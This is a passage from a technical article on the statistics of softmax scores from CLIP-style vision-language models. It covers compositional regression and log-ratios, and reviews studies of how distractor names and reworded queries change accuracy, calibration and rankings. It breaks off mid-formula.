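The softmax scores for a list sum to 1, so any one of them equals 1 minus the sum of the rest. It therefore adds no information to a regression that has an intercept and already includes the others. Each separately normalised list contributes one such redundant column. For example, ten two-option tasks produce 20 columns but only ten independent numbers.

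Because of the redundancy, the data can't determine a separate coefficient for every share. Suppose a linear model predicts an outcome of 3 for an image that is entirely A, 1 for one that is entirely B and 5 for one that is entirely C, with mixtures in between. There are many ways to write this model:

| | Constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C omitted | 5 | −2 | −4 | |
| B omitted | 1 | +2 | | +4 |
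| A omitted | 3 | | −2 | +2 |
| Coefficients sum to zero | 3 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

All four rows give identical predictions for every image, but the coefficient of A is negative, positive, absent or zero. With C omitted, −2 means that the predicted outcome falls by 0.2 when A rises by 0.1 and C falls by 0.1, with B fixed. With B omitted, +2 means that the predicted outcome rises by 0.2 when A rises by 0.1 and B falls by 0.1, with C fixed. A significance test for A's coefficient also tests a different comparison in each version. "More sadness predicts a higher outcome" is therefore incomplete without specifying which scores fall as sadness rises.

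Some methods, such as ridge regression, keep all the columns. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which makes the solution unique. If the shares are on their original scale and the penalty excludes the constant, the coefficients sum to zero. Each coefficient then compares a query with the average of the whole list, so changing the list changes the comparison.

Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, defend regressions on ordinary proportions when the list of components is complete and the components don't overlap. Their main example is the 24-hour day. Its length is fixed, so people who work an extra hour really do have to give up an hour of something else. They analysed 652 people under 60 who reported their time in 14 activities and rated their own health on a four-point scale. The coefficients, which sum to zero, were 0.040 for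 an hour of work and −0.026 for an hour of sleep. Moving one hour from sleep to work was therefore associated with a health rating 0.065 points higher (95 per cent interval 0.027 to 0.105).

Even here, a coefficient by itself is easy to misread. The coefficient for sleep is negative, but the one for personal care is lower, at −0.073, so an extra hour of sleep taken from personal care would be associated with a rating about 0.047 points higher. These associations may not be causal, since poor health may change how people spend their day.

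Most lists of image queries don't meet the conditions for this defence. A researcher can always add another phrase, and a picture can show a sad person, a dog and a family at once. Greenacre and Erb point out that a remainder category can complete some lists, as when "other" covers the unlisted contents of a food. But a query such as "something else" doesn't measure what the other queries leave out, because it is one more text with its own cosine similarity. The defence is stronger if the question limits the options, for instance if someone wants to know only which of four facial expressions fits best in pictures that all show a face.

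### What log-ratios preserve

Aitchison's remedy was to analyse the logarithms of ratios between components. In the two-image example, the log-ratio of A to B is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for image 1 and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for image 2, so the mean is 0. Adding C to the list changes the scores, but log(0.08/0.02) is still 1.39 and log(0.20/0.80) is still −1.39, so the mean is still 0. The person with two sad pictures and one happy one averages 0.46 on either list. Among the four people with depression scores, the log-ratio's correlation with depression stays above 0.99.

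Zeros are a common problem because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Almost half the entries in the time-use survey were zeros, and Greenacre and Erb had to replace them with small positive amounts before taking logarithms. Softmax shares are never exactly zero, but they often become zero when rounded. Researchers who have the logits can avoid the problem by subtracting one logit from another.

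*Robust Regression with Compositional Covariates* (2019) describes the log-contrast model, which dates from 1984, for regression with many components. The model predicts the outcome from the logarithm of every component and requires the coefficients to sum to zero. When the components are softmax shares, this is equivalent to a regression on the logits under the same restriction, because the softmax denominator shifts the logarithm of every share in an image by the same amount and so cancels. Adding a query can still change the fitted coefficients, as adding a predictor can in any regression, but it no longer changes the values of the existing predictors.

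Log-ratios don't always predict better than shares. Greenacre and Erb found that the log-ratio model fitted slightly better on the time-use data. When they predicted the habitat of 74 fish from their stomach contents, the model with shares fitted better, although each model misclassified five fish.

The choice of log-ratio also matters. Aitchison's additive version divides every component by one chosen reference, so each value depends on two queries. His centred version divides by the geometric mean of the whole list, which avoids choosing a reference but brings the list back in. For softmax shares it is

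$$\operatorname{clr}_i = \log\frac{p_i}{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}} = \ell_i - \bar{\ell},$$

where ℓ*ᵢ* is a query's logit and ℓ̄ is the mean logit on the list. On the list of two, A's centred value is 0.69 in image 1 and −0.69 in image 2. Suppose that C's share in image 2 is 0.001. On the list of three, A's values become −0.34 and 1.30, so the order of the images is again reversed. If C's share in image 2 is 0.00001 instead, A's value there is 2.84, although both shares of C would appear as 0.00 in a table with two decimal places.

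Adding a query with logit ℓ to a list of *n* queries with mean logit ℓ̄ shifts every existing centred value in the image by (ℓ̄ − ℓ)/(*n* + 1), so the shift gets smaller as the list gets longer. On a list of 24, a new query whose cosine is 0.06 above the average lowers the centred values by 0.24, though the same query could receive most of the softmax probability. Differences between two centred values in the same image don't change, because the mean cancels.

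Centring can also discard useful information. Clemans used six test scores to predict the grades of 129 University of Washington students over two years. The original scores had a multiple correlation of 0.591 with grades. After he subtracted each student's mean, which is the same operation as centring logits, the correlation fell to 0.470, and it stayed there whichever test he left out. Two of the original tests predicted grades better on their own than all six centred scores together. Subtracting the mean had removed each student's general level of performance, which helped predict grades. The correlation would have stayed the same only if the best weights on the original scores had summed to zero. Whether the general level of an image's cosines is useful depends on the outcome being predicted.

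A log-ratio between two fixed queries does not depend on the rest of the list, even when other queries provide evidence that neither of the two applies. Suppose one of a person's pictures shows a car, with cosines of 0.13 for "sad" and 0.12 for "happy". Its log-ratio is 1, not far below the 1.39 for the picture of a sad person, and both pictures have equal weight in the person's average. If the list had included "a photo of a car", the softmax shares for "sad" and "happy" would probably both have been close to zero, and the picture would have added almost nothing to the average share of either query.

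## Experiments that add options to the list

The cosines in the examples so far are invented. In practice, the effect of a longer list depends on how often an added query matches a picture about as well as the existing ones. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the main controlled test, which kept the pictures the same, added names to the list, and counted how often CLIP still picked the right name.

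### From five names to a hundred

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The insect group, for example, contains bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach. Ren and colleagues treated each group as a small query set, with queries such as "a photo of a bee". They did the same with Entity13 and Living17, two groupings of ImageNet classes. Entity13 has 13 groups of 20 classes, and Living17 has 17 groups of four kinds of animal.

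The study reports three averages:

- Acc-C is the accuracy on closed lists. The pictures come from one group, the list contains only that group's five names, and the result is averaged over all groups.
- Acc-S, for stability, uses the same pictures but adds the names of the other groups, one group at a time. The added names are distractors, because they describe none of the pictures.
- Acc-E, for extensibility, adds each new group's pictures along with its names.

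Write Acc(*T* | *L*) for the percentage of pictures from group *T* that the model classifies correctly when the list is *L*. If *V*ᵢ is one of *N* groups and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the others in random order, then

$$\text{Acc-S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\text{Acc}\big(V_i \mid V_i \cup D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_k\big)\right],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over random orders. The order affects accuracy at the intermediate steps, so Ren and colleagues drew 100 orders for each group. The results for CIFAR-100 were:

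| Model | Acc-C | Acc-E | Acc-S | Fall from Acc-C to Acc-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 54.9 | 13.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 9.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 7.7 |
| SLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 13.5 |
| DeCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 8.3 |
| CoOp, ViT-B/16 | 83.6 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 6.9 |

ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are designs for the image encoder. SLIP and DeCLIP are variants of CLIP with extra training objectives. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from 16 labelled pictures per class, so it isn't a zero-shot method.

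Acc-E and Acc-S are nearly the same on CIFAR-100 and don't count as separate findings, because at each step both procedures score a typical picture against the names from its own group and some randomly chosen other groups. The main difference is that Acc-E also includes the starting point, before other groups' names are added. When every group has the same number of pictures, Acc-E should be about (Acc-C + (*N* − 1) × Acc-S)/*N*. For ViT-B/16 this gives 72.4, and the study reports 72.6.

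Both figures also average over the whole expansion, including the early steps with only ten or fifteen names, so they understate the loss on the full list. On the insect pictures, ViT-B/32 scored 81.2 per cent with five names and 57.0 per cent with all 100. Added queries can't change the order of the old ones, so they can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The whole drop therefore comes from the 24.2 per cent of insect pictures for which a name from outside the group overtook the correct name.

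On the ImageNet groups, the three original CLIP models lost only 1.9 to 3.2 points, probably because of how the groups divide the classes. A Living17 group of four salamanders already contains the names most easily confused with each other, and the rest of the list consists of other animals. But CIFAR-100 puts some close relatives, such as "fox" and "wolf", in different groups.

### Related and unrelated names

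The loss varied widely between groups. Averaged over the expansion, ViT-B/32 lost 21.08 points on medium-sized mammals (fox, porcupine, possum, raccoon and skunk), which resemble animals in other CIFAR-100 groups, such as wolves, squirrels, mice and hamsters. It lost 0.53 points on flowers, which appear in no other group.

The insects show the same pattern. With five names on the list, the error rate was 18.8 per cent, or 4.7 points for each of the four wrong names. Adding 95 more names raised the error rate by 24.2 points, or about 0.25 points per name.

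Ren and colleagues also merged whole image collections. Combining CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 74.7 per cent on the separate lists to an Acc-S of 43.3 per cent. When they combined collections of flower species, pet breeds and car models, accuracy stayed at 72.3 per cent.

Part of the 31-point fall comes from how the test scores answers. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the merged lists but kept overlapping names, such as "cat" from CIFAR-10 and "tiger cat" from ImageNet. If a picture labelled "cat" shows a tiger cat, the answer "tiger cat" is correct, but the test counts it as an error. Overlapping names also split the softmax share between them, as "happy" and "joyful" did.

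Merging the flower, pet and car collections also exposes a weakness in Acc-E. ViT-B/16 lost 2.7 points on that measure, although the distractors had no measurable effect. The drop probably occurred because Acc-E pools the pictures, so larger collections count for more, while Acc-C gives each collection equal weight.

Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2022) tested related and unrelated names separately in *LASP*. LASP is a method for tuning CLIP with a few labelled pictures per class. For the unrelated names, they combined the class lists of four collections: 10 types of terrain in satellite images, 101 foods, 102 flowers and 37 breeds of cat and dog. Accuracy typically fell by 1 to 2 points when each model had to choose among all 250 names.

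They also added related names from the same broad category as each list, 65 for flowers and 53 for food. Their summary score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on classes with and without training pictures, fell from 77.7 to 70.2 for flowers and from 87.3 to 83.1 for food. The flower score therefore fell more with 65 related names than with 148 unrelated ones.

The satellite images were an exception. Accuracy on the classes without training pictures fell from 64.6 to 55.8 per cent when the 240 unrelated names were added to the list. Bulat and Tzimiropoulos point out that this list grew 25-fold. But accuracy on the satellite classes that did have training pictures barely changed, from 86.3 to 86.0 per cent, so that growth can't be the whole explanation. Unrelated names may do more harm when the model already recognises the correct class poorly. Because LASP adjusts the prompts and part of the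 image encoder, the drops in accuracy could be different for unmodified CLIP.

Adding a few carefully chosen names can lower accuracy more than adding a long list of ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet, a large lexical database, for the three that would lower accuracy most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" to the ten CIFAR-10 class names cut accuracy by 52.7 points.

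Ren and colleagues observe that these words are less concrete than "flower", and suspect that CLIP represents abstract words poorly. A simpler explanation for at least two of them is that they describe the pictures. Equidae is the horse family, and CIFAR-10 includes horses. "Bitmap" fits almost any tiny, blocky picture. The result is a worst case, since the researchers selected the words for the harm they do. It still matters to anyone who writes a query set by hand, because a list can easily contain a phrase that overlaps with another or describes the style of every picture.

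### How close the wrong queries come

Ren and colleagues looked for the cause in the cosine similarities. For ViT-B/32 and 15 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the similarity between a picture and the query for its class averaged 0.26, compared with 0.20 over all pairs of pictures and queries. At CLIP's scale factor of 100, a gap of 0.06 gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the correct query, so a typical wrong query would receive almost none of the softmax total.

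The best wrong query is much closer. The median margin, which is the similarity of the correct query minus that of the best wrong one, was 0.005. At that margin, the odds in favour of the correct query over the best wrong one are only about 1.65 to 1, so a list of just those two would give them 0.62 and 0.38. Half of the pictures have a margin no larger than this, so the correct query gets at most 0.62 on them whenever the list includes the best wrong query.

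The margin is only indirect evidence about new names, because it compares names already on the list. A new query changes the answer only if it scores higher than the current winner. But if the closest existing name usually scores within a few thousandths of the correct one, other names of the same sort are likely to come as close.

The study then relates the small margins to the arrangement of the vectors, using two measures:

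- Alignment is the average squared distance between a picture's vector and the text vector for its class. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. ViT-B/32 has an alignment of 1.48, which matches the average cosine of 0.26. Lower is better.
- Uniformity shows how evenly the vectors spread out. It is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two vectors of the same type. It is 0 if all the vectors coincide and becomes more negative as they move apart.

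The text vectors of ViT-B/16 have a uniformity of −0.97, the value they would have if every pair of class names had a cosine similarity of about 0.76. For CoOp, uniformity is −3.16, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.21. Ren and colleagues conclude that CLIP's text vectors are too close together, and that spreading them out would make its predictions more stable.

Their own results give this explanation only modest support. DeCLIP and the original ViT-B/32 have the same type of image encoder. DeCLIP's text vectors are much more spread out (−2.96 against −0.96), but its accuracy fell only slightly less (8.3 points against 9.1). SLIP's text vectors are almost as spread out as DeCLIP's, yet its accuracy fell the most in the table, by 13.5 points. Ren and colleagues attribute SLIP's weakness to its smaller training collection. ResNet-101 has the best alignment, at 1.15, but its accuracy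 fell nearly as much as SLIP's.

The softmax formula suggests why uniformity predicts so little. If all the text vectors share a common component, they lie close together, but that component adds the same amount to every query's cosine with a given picture, so the softmax shares don't change. Crowding does harm only to the extent that it reduces the differences between the queries' cosines.

In a more direct test, Ren and colleagues tried to increase the margins. They searched CLIP-style training data for captions suited to each class, averaged the vectors of 100 such captions, and mixed the average into the class's text vector with a weight of 0.25. The median margin for ViT-B/32 doubled to 0.010, which raises the odds to 2.7 to 1. Accuracy on the short lists rose by 0.5 points and Acc-S by 1.7, so larger margins came with somewhat better resistance to distractors.

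### What accuracy leaves out

A longer list makes the task harder, so some loss of accuracy is inevitable. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time with five names and 1 per cent of the time with 100. A fall from 68.3 to 54.9 is therefore not by itself evidence of a defect in CLIP.

The average share on a list of *n* queries is 1/*n*, so the baseline falls as the list grows. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) simulated random logits and found that the largest share fell steadily as the number of classes increased. A lower largest share on a longer list is therefore expected even when the scores contain no information about the image.

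The comparisons between related and unrelated names are more informative, because list length can't explain them. Merging the flower, pet and car lists made each list considerably longer without any loss, and adding 65 related names caused a larger loss than adding 148 unrelated ones.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect most changes in the shares. Suppose a picture of a bee has a cosine of 0.26 with "bee" and 0.20 with each of the four other insects. The share of "bee" is 0.99. Adding a query with a cosine of 0.255 reduces it to 0.62, but "bee" is still the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. If the added query had a cosine of 0.261, the share of "bee" would be 0.47 and the answer would count as an error.

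Likewise, pictures that the model got wrong from the start remain errors when the list grows, though their shares may change a great deal. The loss of 0.53 points for flowers shows that distractors rarely overtook the correct flower, but it doesn't measure how much of its share they took.

The accuracy figures set a minimum on how much the shares changed. When a new name overtakes the correct one, the correct name must have less than half of the total. The model classified at least 24.2 per cent of the insect pictures correctly with five names but ranked a new name first on the full list of 100. Ren and colleagues didn't publish the shares themselves, so the typical change is unknown.

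### Newer encoders

These tests used models from 2021 and 2022, and image encoders have since improved. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025, identifies 85.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and that all the newer models it tested do much better than the original CLIP. These scores come from a fixed list of 1,000 names. The model's own report, *SigLIP 2* (2025), also uses standard lists to test classification on ImageNet and related collections.

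There is less evidence on longer lists. *Neural Catalog* (2025), a study of species recognition, reports that all the vision-language models it tested did significantly worse with an open vocabulary. The most detailed results come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues collected 655 ImageNet pictures that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. They then added other names to the 1,000 class names and calculated what share of the softmax total the original names kept.

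This quantity is 1 − *q*, the factor by which adding the names multiplies every old share. Rozumnyi and colleagues used it to detect the 655 outsiders. They set a threshold that 95 per cent of about 48,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures passed, and measured the percentage of outsiders that also passed. A low percentage means that the added names reduced the old shares more for the outsiders than for the ordinary pictures.

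| Names added to the 1,000 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike any of the 1,000 | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the 1,000 | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names for the outsiders | 33.6% | 6.0% |

The 522 names that describe the outsiders separated the two sets of pictures far better than thousands of other names did, and the difference was greater for SigLIP 2. So the factor 1 − *q* still varies with the content of the picture in a recent encoder, which is what allows a longer list to reorder pictures. However, the percentages depend only on how the pictures rank, so the result would look the same whether the ordinary pictures kept 99 per cent of their original shares or 20 per cent.

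Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, tested the effect of adding names in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel with the highest-scoring name. Adding one name similar to an existing class reduced that class's intersection over union (the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover) by 8.49 points. The loss grew with the similarity between the two names, and control names had no effect. When Yan tried all 1,459 names from a large list, the harmful ones had a median cosine similarity of 0.95 with the class they affected, which supports the view that similarity matters more than abstractness.

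The same kind of addition also worked on SAM 3, a 2025 segmentation model that handles each name separately, but only after Yan made the model vulnerable by having the two names compete for the same pixels.

SigLIP models are trained by scoring each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid, instead of using a softmax over the batch. *Language as a Label* found that SigLIP had a smaller gap between its two highest scores than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, two open models trained with a softmax. A smaller gap could make SigLIP's top answer easier to overturn, though the paper didn't test this by adding names. None of these studies reports how much an individual query's share changes on SigLIP 2 or a later encoder when the list grows, and no other published work seems to have measured it.

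### One calibration constant for different lists

Calibration is another way to compare lists. If shares mean roughly the same thing on short and long lists, a correction fitted on one list should work on another. Levine and colleagues tested this by applying the constant they had fitted on ImageNet's 1,000 names to lists of 10, 100 and 397 names.

For a given model, the best constant was about the same for every list and wording tested. The ImageNet constant reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in all nine models tested, though a constant fitted separately on each test collection reduced it more. For a ResNet-50 trained on a small collection, the gap was 26.7 percentage points before correction, 7.6 with the ImageNet constant and 2.6 with the separately fitted constants.

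*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 models, including SigLIP. A constant fitted on CIFAR-10's ten names significantly reduced the calibration error on drawings, sketches and other renderings of ImageNet classes. Constants also carried over between broad names such as "spider" and specific ones such as "black widow", although matching the level of detail worked slightly better. The visual difference between two collections explained the remaining error only when the researchers also considered how similar the collections' labels were.

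These results support reading a share as a probability, within limits. The same query can get different shares on two lists even when the scores on both are well calibrated. For example, a picture might get 0.9 for "bee" on the list of insects and 0.6 on the list of 100. Both scores are well calibrated if 90 per cent of the top answers with a share of 0.9 are correct on the short list, and 60 per cent of those with a share of 0.6 are correct on the long one. The constant corrects the model's confidence in its choice among the names offered, and that choice is harder when there are more names.

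The tests also used lists that matched their pictures. One of Tu and colleagues' collections contains only some of ImageNet's classes, and they removed the names of the missing classes before calculating the shares. They therefore didn't test whether the constant still works when the list includes distractors.

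## Experiments that change the wording of queries

Rewording a query can change the softmax scores even if the number of queries stays the same. "Human", for example, could become "a person" or "a photo of somebody". Each wording has its own text vector, and therefore its own cosine similarity to the image.

In the first example, "human", "text" and "fruit" had cosines of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. Suppose the researcher replaces "human" with a synonymous phrase whose cosine is 0.01 higher or lower.

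| Query | Original wording (0.20) | New wording at 0.21 | New wording at 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human", or its replacement | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.422 |
| "text" | 0.245 | 0.114 | 0.422 |
| "fruit" | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.155 |

The share of "text" is almost four times as high in the last column as in the one before it, though neither the picture nor the word "text" has changed. In general, if a rewording changes a query's cosine by δ, its odds against the rest of the list change by a factor of *c* = exp(αδ). A share of *p* becomes

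$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{1 - p + c\,p},$$

and every other share is divided by 1 − *p* + *cp*. At CLIP's scale factor, a δ of 0.01 raises a share of 0.5 to 0.73, but a share of 0.001 only to 0.0027.

A new template, such as "a photo of a {label}" in place of the bare label, changes every query. If it raised all the cosines equally, the shares would stay the same. Suppose instead that it raises the cosines for "human" and "fruit" by 0.03 and the cosine for "text" by 0.02. The share of "text" then falls from 0.245 to 0.107, even though its cosine with the picture rose.

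### The same rewording on different pictures

The size of δ depends on the picture, because δ = *v* · (*t*′ − *t*), where *v* is the image vector and *t* and *t*′ are the text vectors of the old and new wordings. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people can describe what vision models respond to, gives an example with pictures of stingrays. On the full images, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both had a similarity of 0.312, so δ was 0. On close crops they had 0.261 and 0.290, so δ was 0.029. At a scale factor of 100, that difference gives the longer phrase odds of 18 to 1 over the shorter one.

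Even a rewording that added the same amount to a query's cosine on every picture could reorder the pictures. It would multiply that query's odds by a constant, so the pictures would keep their order on the reworded query. But the other queries lose more on pictures where the reworded query already had a large share. In this invented example, a new phrase for "sad" scores 0.01 higher than the old one on both pictures:

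| | "Happy" before | "Sad" before | "Dog" before | "Happy" after | "Sad" after | "Dog" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Picture 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Picture 1 had the higher "happy" score before the change and has the lower one after it, although the query "happy" was not reworded. The log-ratio of "happy" to "sad" falls by exactly 1 on both pictures, so comparing the pictures by log-ratio would give the same difference before and after this rewording. That difference would change if δ varied between pictures.

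Researchers have tested new templates, new class names, and paraphrases or small edits of free-form queries. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or rankings. Like the tests with longer lists, they miss any change in the softmax shares that leaves the answer the same.

### Templates and class names

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* tested both kinds of change on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It mainly used SigLIP 2 and also reports differences from OpenCLIP. The figures below are percentages of validation pictures classified correctly. "Itap" is an internet abbreviation for "I took a picture".

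| Wording | SigLIP 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet name alone | 81.08 | 80.95 |
| Revised name alone | 83.38 | 83.04 |
| "itap of a …" | 84.53 | 83.95 |
| "a bad photo of the …" | 83.97 | 83.27 |
| "a photo of the large …" | 82.32 | 83.16 |
| "a photo of the small …" | 81.75 | 83.15 |
| "art of the …" | 81.35 | 81.16 |
| "a … in a video game" | 80.01 | 82.72 |
| "a origami …" | 79.94 | 80.36 |

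All the templates use the revised names. ImageNet took its original names from WordNet, and some are ambiguous. For example, two classes are called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the query is the name alone, both classes have the same text vector, so they get equal shares on every picture. OpenAI wrote clearer names for CLIP, and later researchers revised them again. Changing from the WordNet names to the latest set raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by 2.3 points, but the latest set did no better than OpenAI's, which scored 83.48%.

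The best and worst templates differ by 4.6 points for SigLIP 2 and by 3.6 for OpenCLIP. The video-game template is 4.5 points worse than the best template for SigLIP 2, but only 1.2 points worse for OpenCLIP. A more accurate model can therefore be more sensitive to the template. These ranges depend on which templates the researchers included, and few people would choose the origami template for ordinary photographs.

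Changing the template changes the answer for many pictures, but many of these changes cancel out in the overall accuracy. SigLIP 2 would get 91.96 per cent of the pictures right if someone who knew the correct labels picked the best template for each one. The best single template, "itap of a", gets 84.53 per cent. So for at least 7.4 per cent of the pictures, or about 3,700 of the 50,000, "itap of a" gives a wrong answer and another template gives the right one. On each of these pictures, changing only the template raises the ratio of the correct query's share to some rival's from below 1 to above 1.

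Choosing the best template for each class raised accuracy to 89.96 per cent. This is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the templates with the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Some of the choices are hard to explain. The origami template was best for "polecat", with 84 per cent correct against 52 for the runner-up, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32 per cent of the polecat pictures are labelled correctly, and the researchers observed that odd templates tend to do well on badly labelled classes. A template can therefore fit the labelling errors in a test set, and a researcher who picks the phrasing that best matches a few labels runs the same risk.

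*Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger template effect in a model that places images and texts in a curved, or hyperbolic, space. The paper compares this model with two earlier hyperbolic models on 16 image collections. For foods, birds and flowers, the standard test used terse templates such as "flowers : {label}." and "bird pics : {label}." The researchers replaced these with "a photo of a {label}." and kept everything else the same.

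| Model | Food, birds and flowers, terse templates | Same, photo template | All 16 collections, terse templates | Same, photo template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.09 | 35.90 | 44.82 | 45.33 |
| UNCHA | 33.90 | 37.86 | 46.69 | 47.41 |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26 | 42.11 | 40.55 | 47.84 |

Random guessing would average about 0.8 per cent on the three collections, so Hyper3-CLIP recognised almost nothing with the terse templates. With the photo template it was the best of the three models. Which models came first and last over all 16 collections also depended on the template. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that their training may be responsible, since it used phrases of several words instead of short labels to train the text encoder. The same change moved the other two models by only 2.8 and 4.0 points, so the collapse isn't typical. But a researcher could not have predicted it from the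 pictures and class names, and without labels to check against would have seen only shares that summed to 1 as usual.

### Paraphrases, keywords and punctuation

Class names are short and fit into templates, but many research queries are whole phrases. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, edited 190 phrases of this kind, taken from an annual video-search competition. They ranked about a million video frames by cosine similarity to each phrase, edited the phrase, and ranked the frames again with seven CLIP-style models. Their edits fall into three groups:

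- Lexical edits change the surface of the text, through typing errors, capital letters or punctuation.
- Syntactic edits cut the phrase down to its keywords, or to its nouns and adjectives, and sometimes shuffle the words that remain.
- Semantic edits replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole phrase.

This test ranks frames by cosine, without a softmax or competing queries. An edit that raised every frame's cosine by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, so the test isolates the part of δ that varies between frames.

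The rankings changed substantially. Tran and Rossetto measured instability on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (no overlap), with more weight on the top results, and their statistical model gave a baseline of 0.568. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap between the top results for the original and reworded queries, and cutting a phrase to its keywords also changed them considerably. Shuffling the words had less effect than removing some of them, which suggests that the text encoders treat a phrase partly as an unordered collection of words. Surface edits had the least effect. Most of the models convert capitals to lower case, so changing capitalization left their rankings identical, but adding a single full stop could change the results.

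Comparing the top results from a ranking of a million frames is a demanding test of whether paraphrases agree, because many frames there must have almost the same cosine, and a shift of a few thousandths can replace much of the first page. Over a few thousand varied pictures, the scores for two paraphrases might correlate well even if their ten highest-scoring pictures differ. Tran and Rossetto didn't report such correlations.

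They also asked which edits disturb the ranking more than their size would predict. Their brittleness index divides the instability by the cosine distance between the original and edited text vectors, rescales the result by the average distance between unrelated queries, and takes the logarithm. Punctuation and other surface edits scored highest. The choice of distance may explain part of that result, because small edits would score higher on this index even in a model that responded evenly to edits of every size. Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) grows with the square of the straight-line distance between the vectors, while the change in an image's cosine similarity to the query is proportional to the straight-line distance itself. An edit with a hundredth of the cosine distance therefore moves the vector a tenth as far. If it also disturbs the ranking a tenth as much, its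 ratio of instability to cosine distance is ten times as high.

Two of the seven models were more stable than the rest. One had extra training on misspelled text, and the other used a large language model as its text encoder. The latter did somewhat better on paraphrases but poorly on ungrammatical phrases.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) tested how CLIP's choice among the people in a photograph changes with the query. An object detector marked every person in 263 photographs, which averaged seven people each. For each query, CLIP then chose the person whose cropped image had the highest cosine similarity to the text. The six queries were "a person", "a human", "a pedestrian", "people", "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". Across these queries, CLIP chose an average of 2.11 different people per photograph.

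Some of that variation is correct, since a good model should choose different people for "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". Those two queries led to different choices most often, on 46 per cent of the photographs. The near-synonyms are more informative. "A person" and "a human" led to different choices on 17 per cent of the photographs, "a person" and "a pedestrian" on 24 per cent, and "a human" and "a pedestrian" on 26 per cent. These rates probably understate the problem for crowded scenes, because the choices can't differ when a photograph has only one detected person.

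The text vectors for "a person" and "a human" have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Across all 15 pairs of queries, the similarity between two texts had a correlation of −0.58 with how often they disagreed, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Deka and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the rule of taking the highest score, which turns a small difference in cosine into a different choice. That rule does amplify small differences, but a simpler explanation for the weak correlation is that δ depends on both how far the text vector moved and in which direction, while the similarity between two texts measures only how far.

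Similar text vectors also don't guarantee that a picture's cosine will stay nearly the same when the wording changes. The change can't exceed the straight-line distance between the two text vectors, which is √(2 − 2 × 0.94), or about 0.35, for "a person" and "a human". The real changes are surely much smaller, but two wordings would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.99995 to guarantee a change of no more than 0.01 on every picture.

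### Averaging and weighting the wordings

The usual way to avoid relying on one poor template is to average the text vectors from many templates. On ImageNet, averaging the seven templates gave SigLIP 2 an accuracy of 85.03 per cent, half a point above the best single template and five points above the worst. Even the poor templates helped when included in the average. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* also reports a lower accuracy, 83.87 per cent, from keeping the text vectors separate and choosing the class of the one closest to the image.

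Averaging over templates works best at reducing effects that differ between templates. It does not remove the effect of the label choice, because "a blurry photo of a sad person" and "a close-up of a sad person" both contain "sad". If "unhappy" scores differently from "sad" before averaging, it probably still will afterwards.

It also changes the cosines in a way that matters when only some queries on a list have averaged vectors. The average of several different vectors is shorter than 1, so the usual procedure rescales it. Suppose there are *K* templates and the resulting text vectors have an average cosine similarity of *r* with one another. The picture's cosine with the rescaled average is

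$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\bar s}{L}, \qquad L = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}},$$

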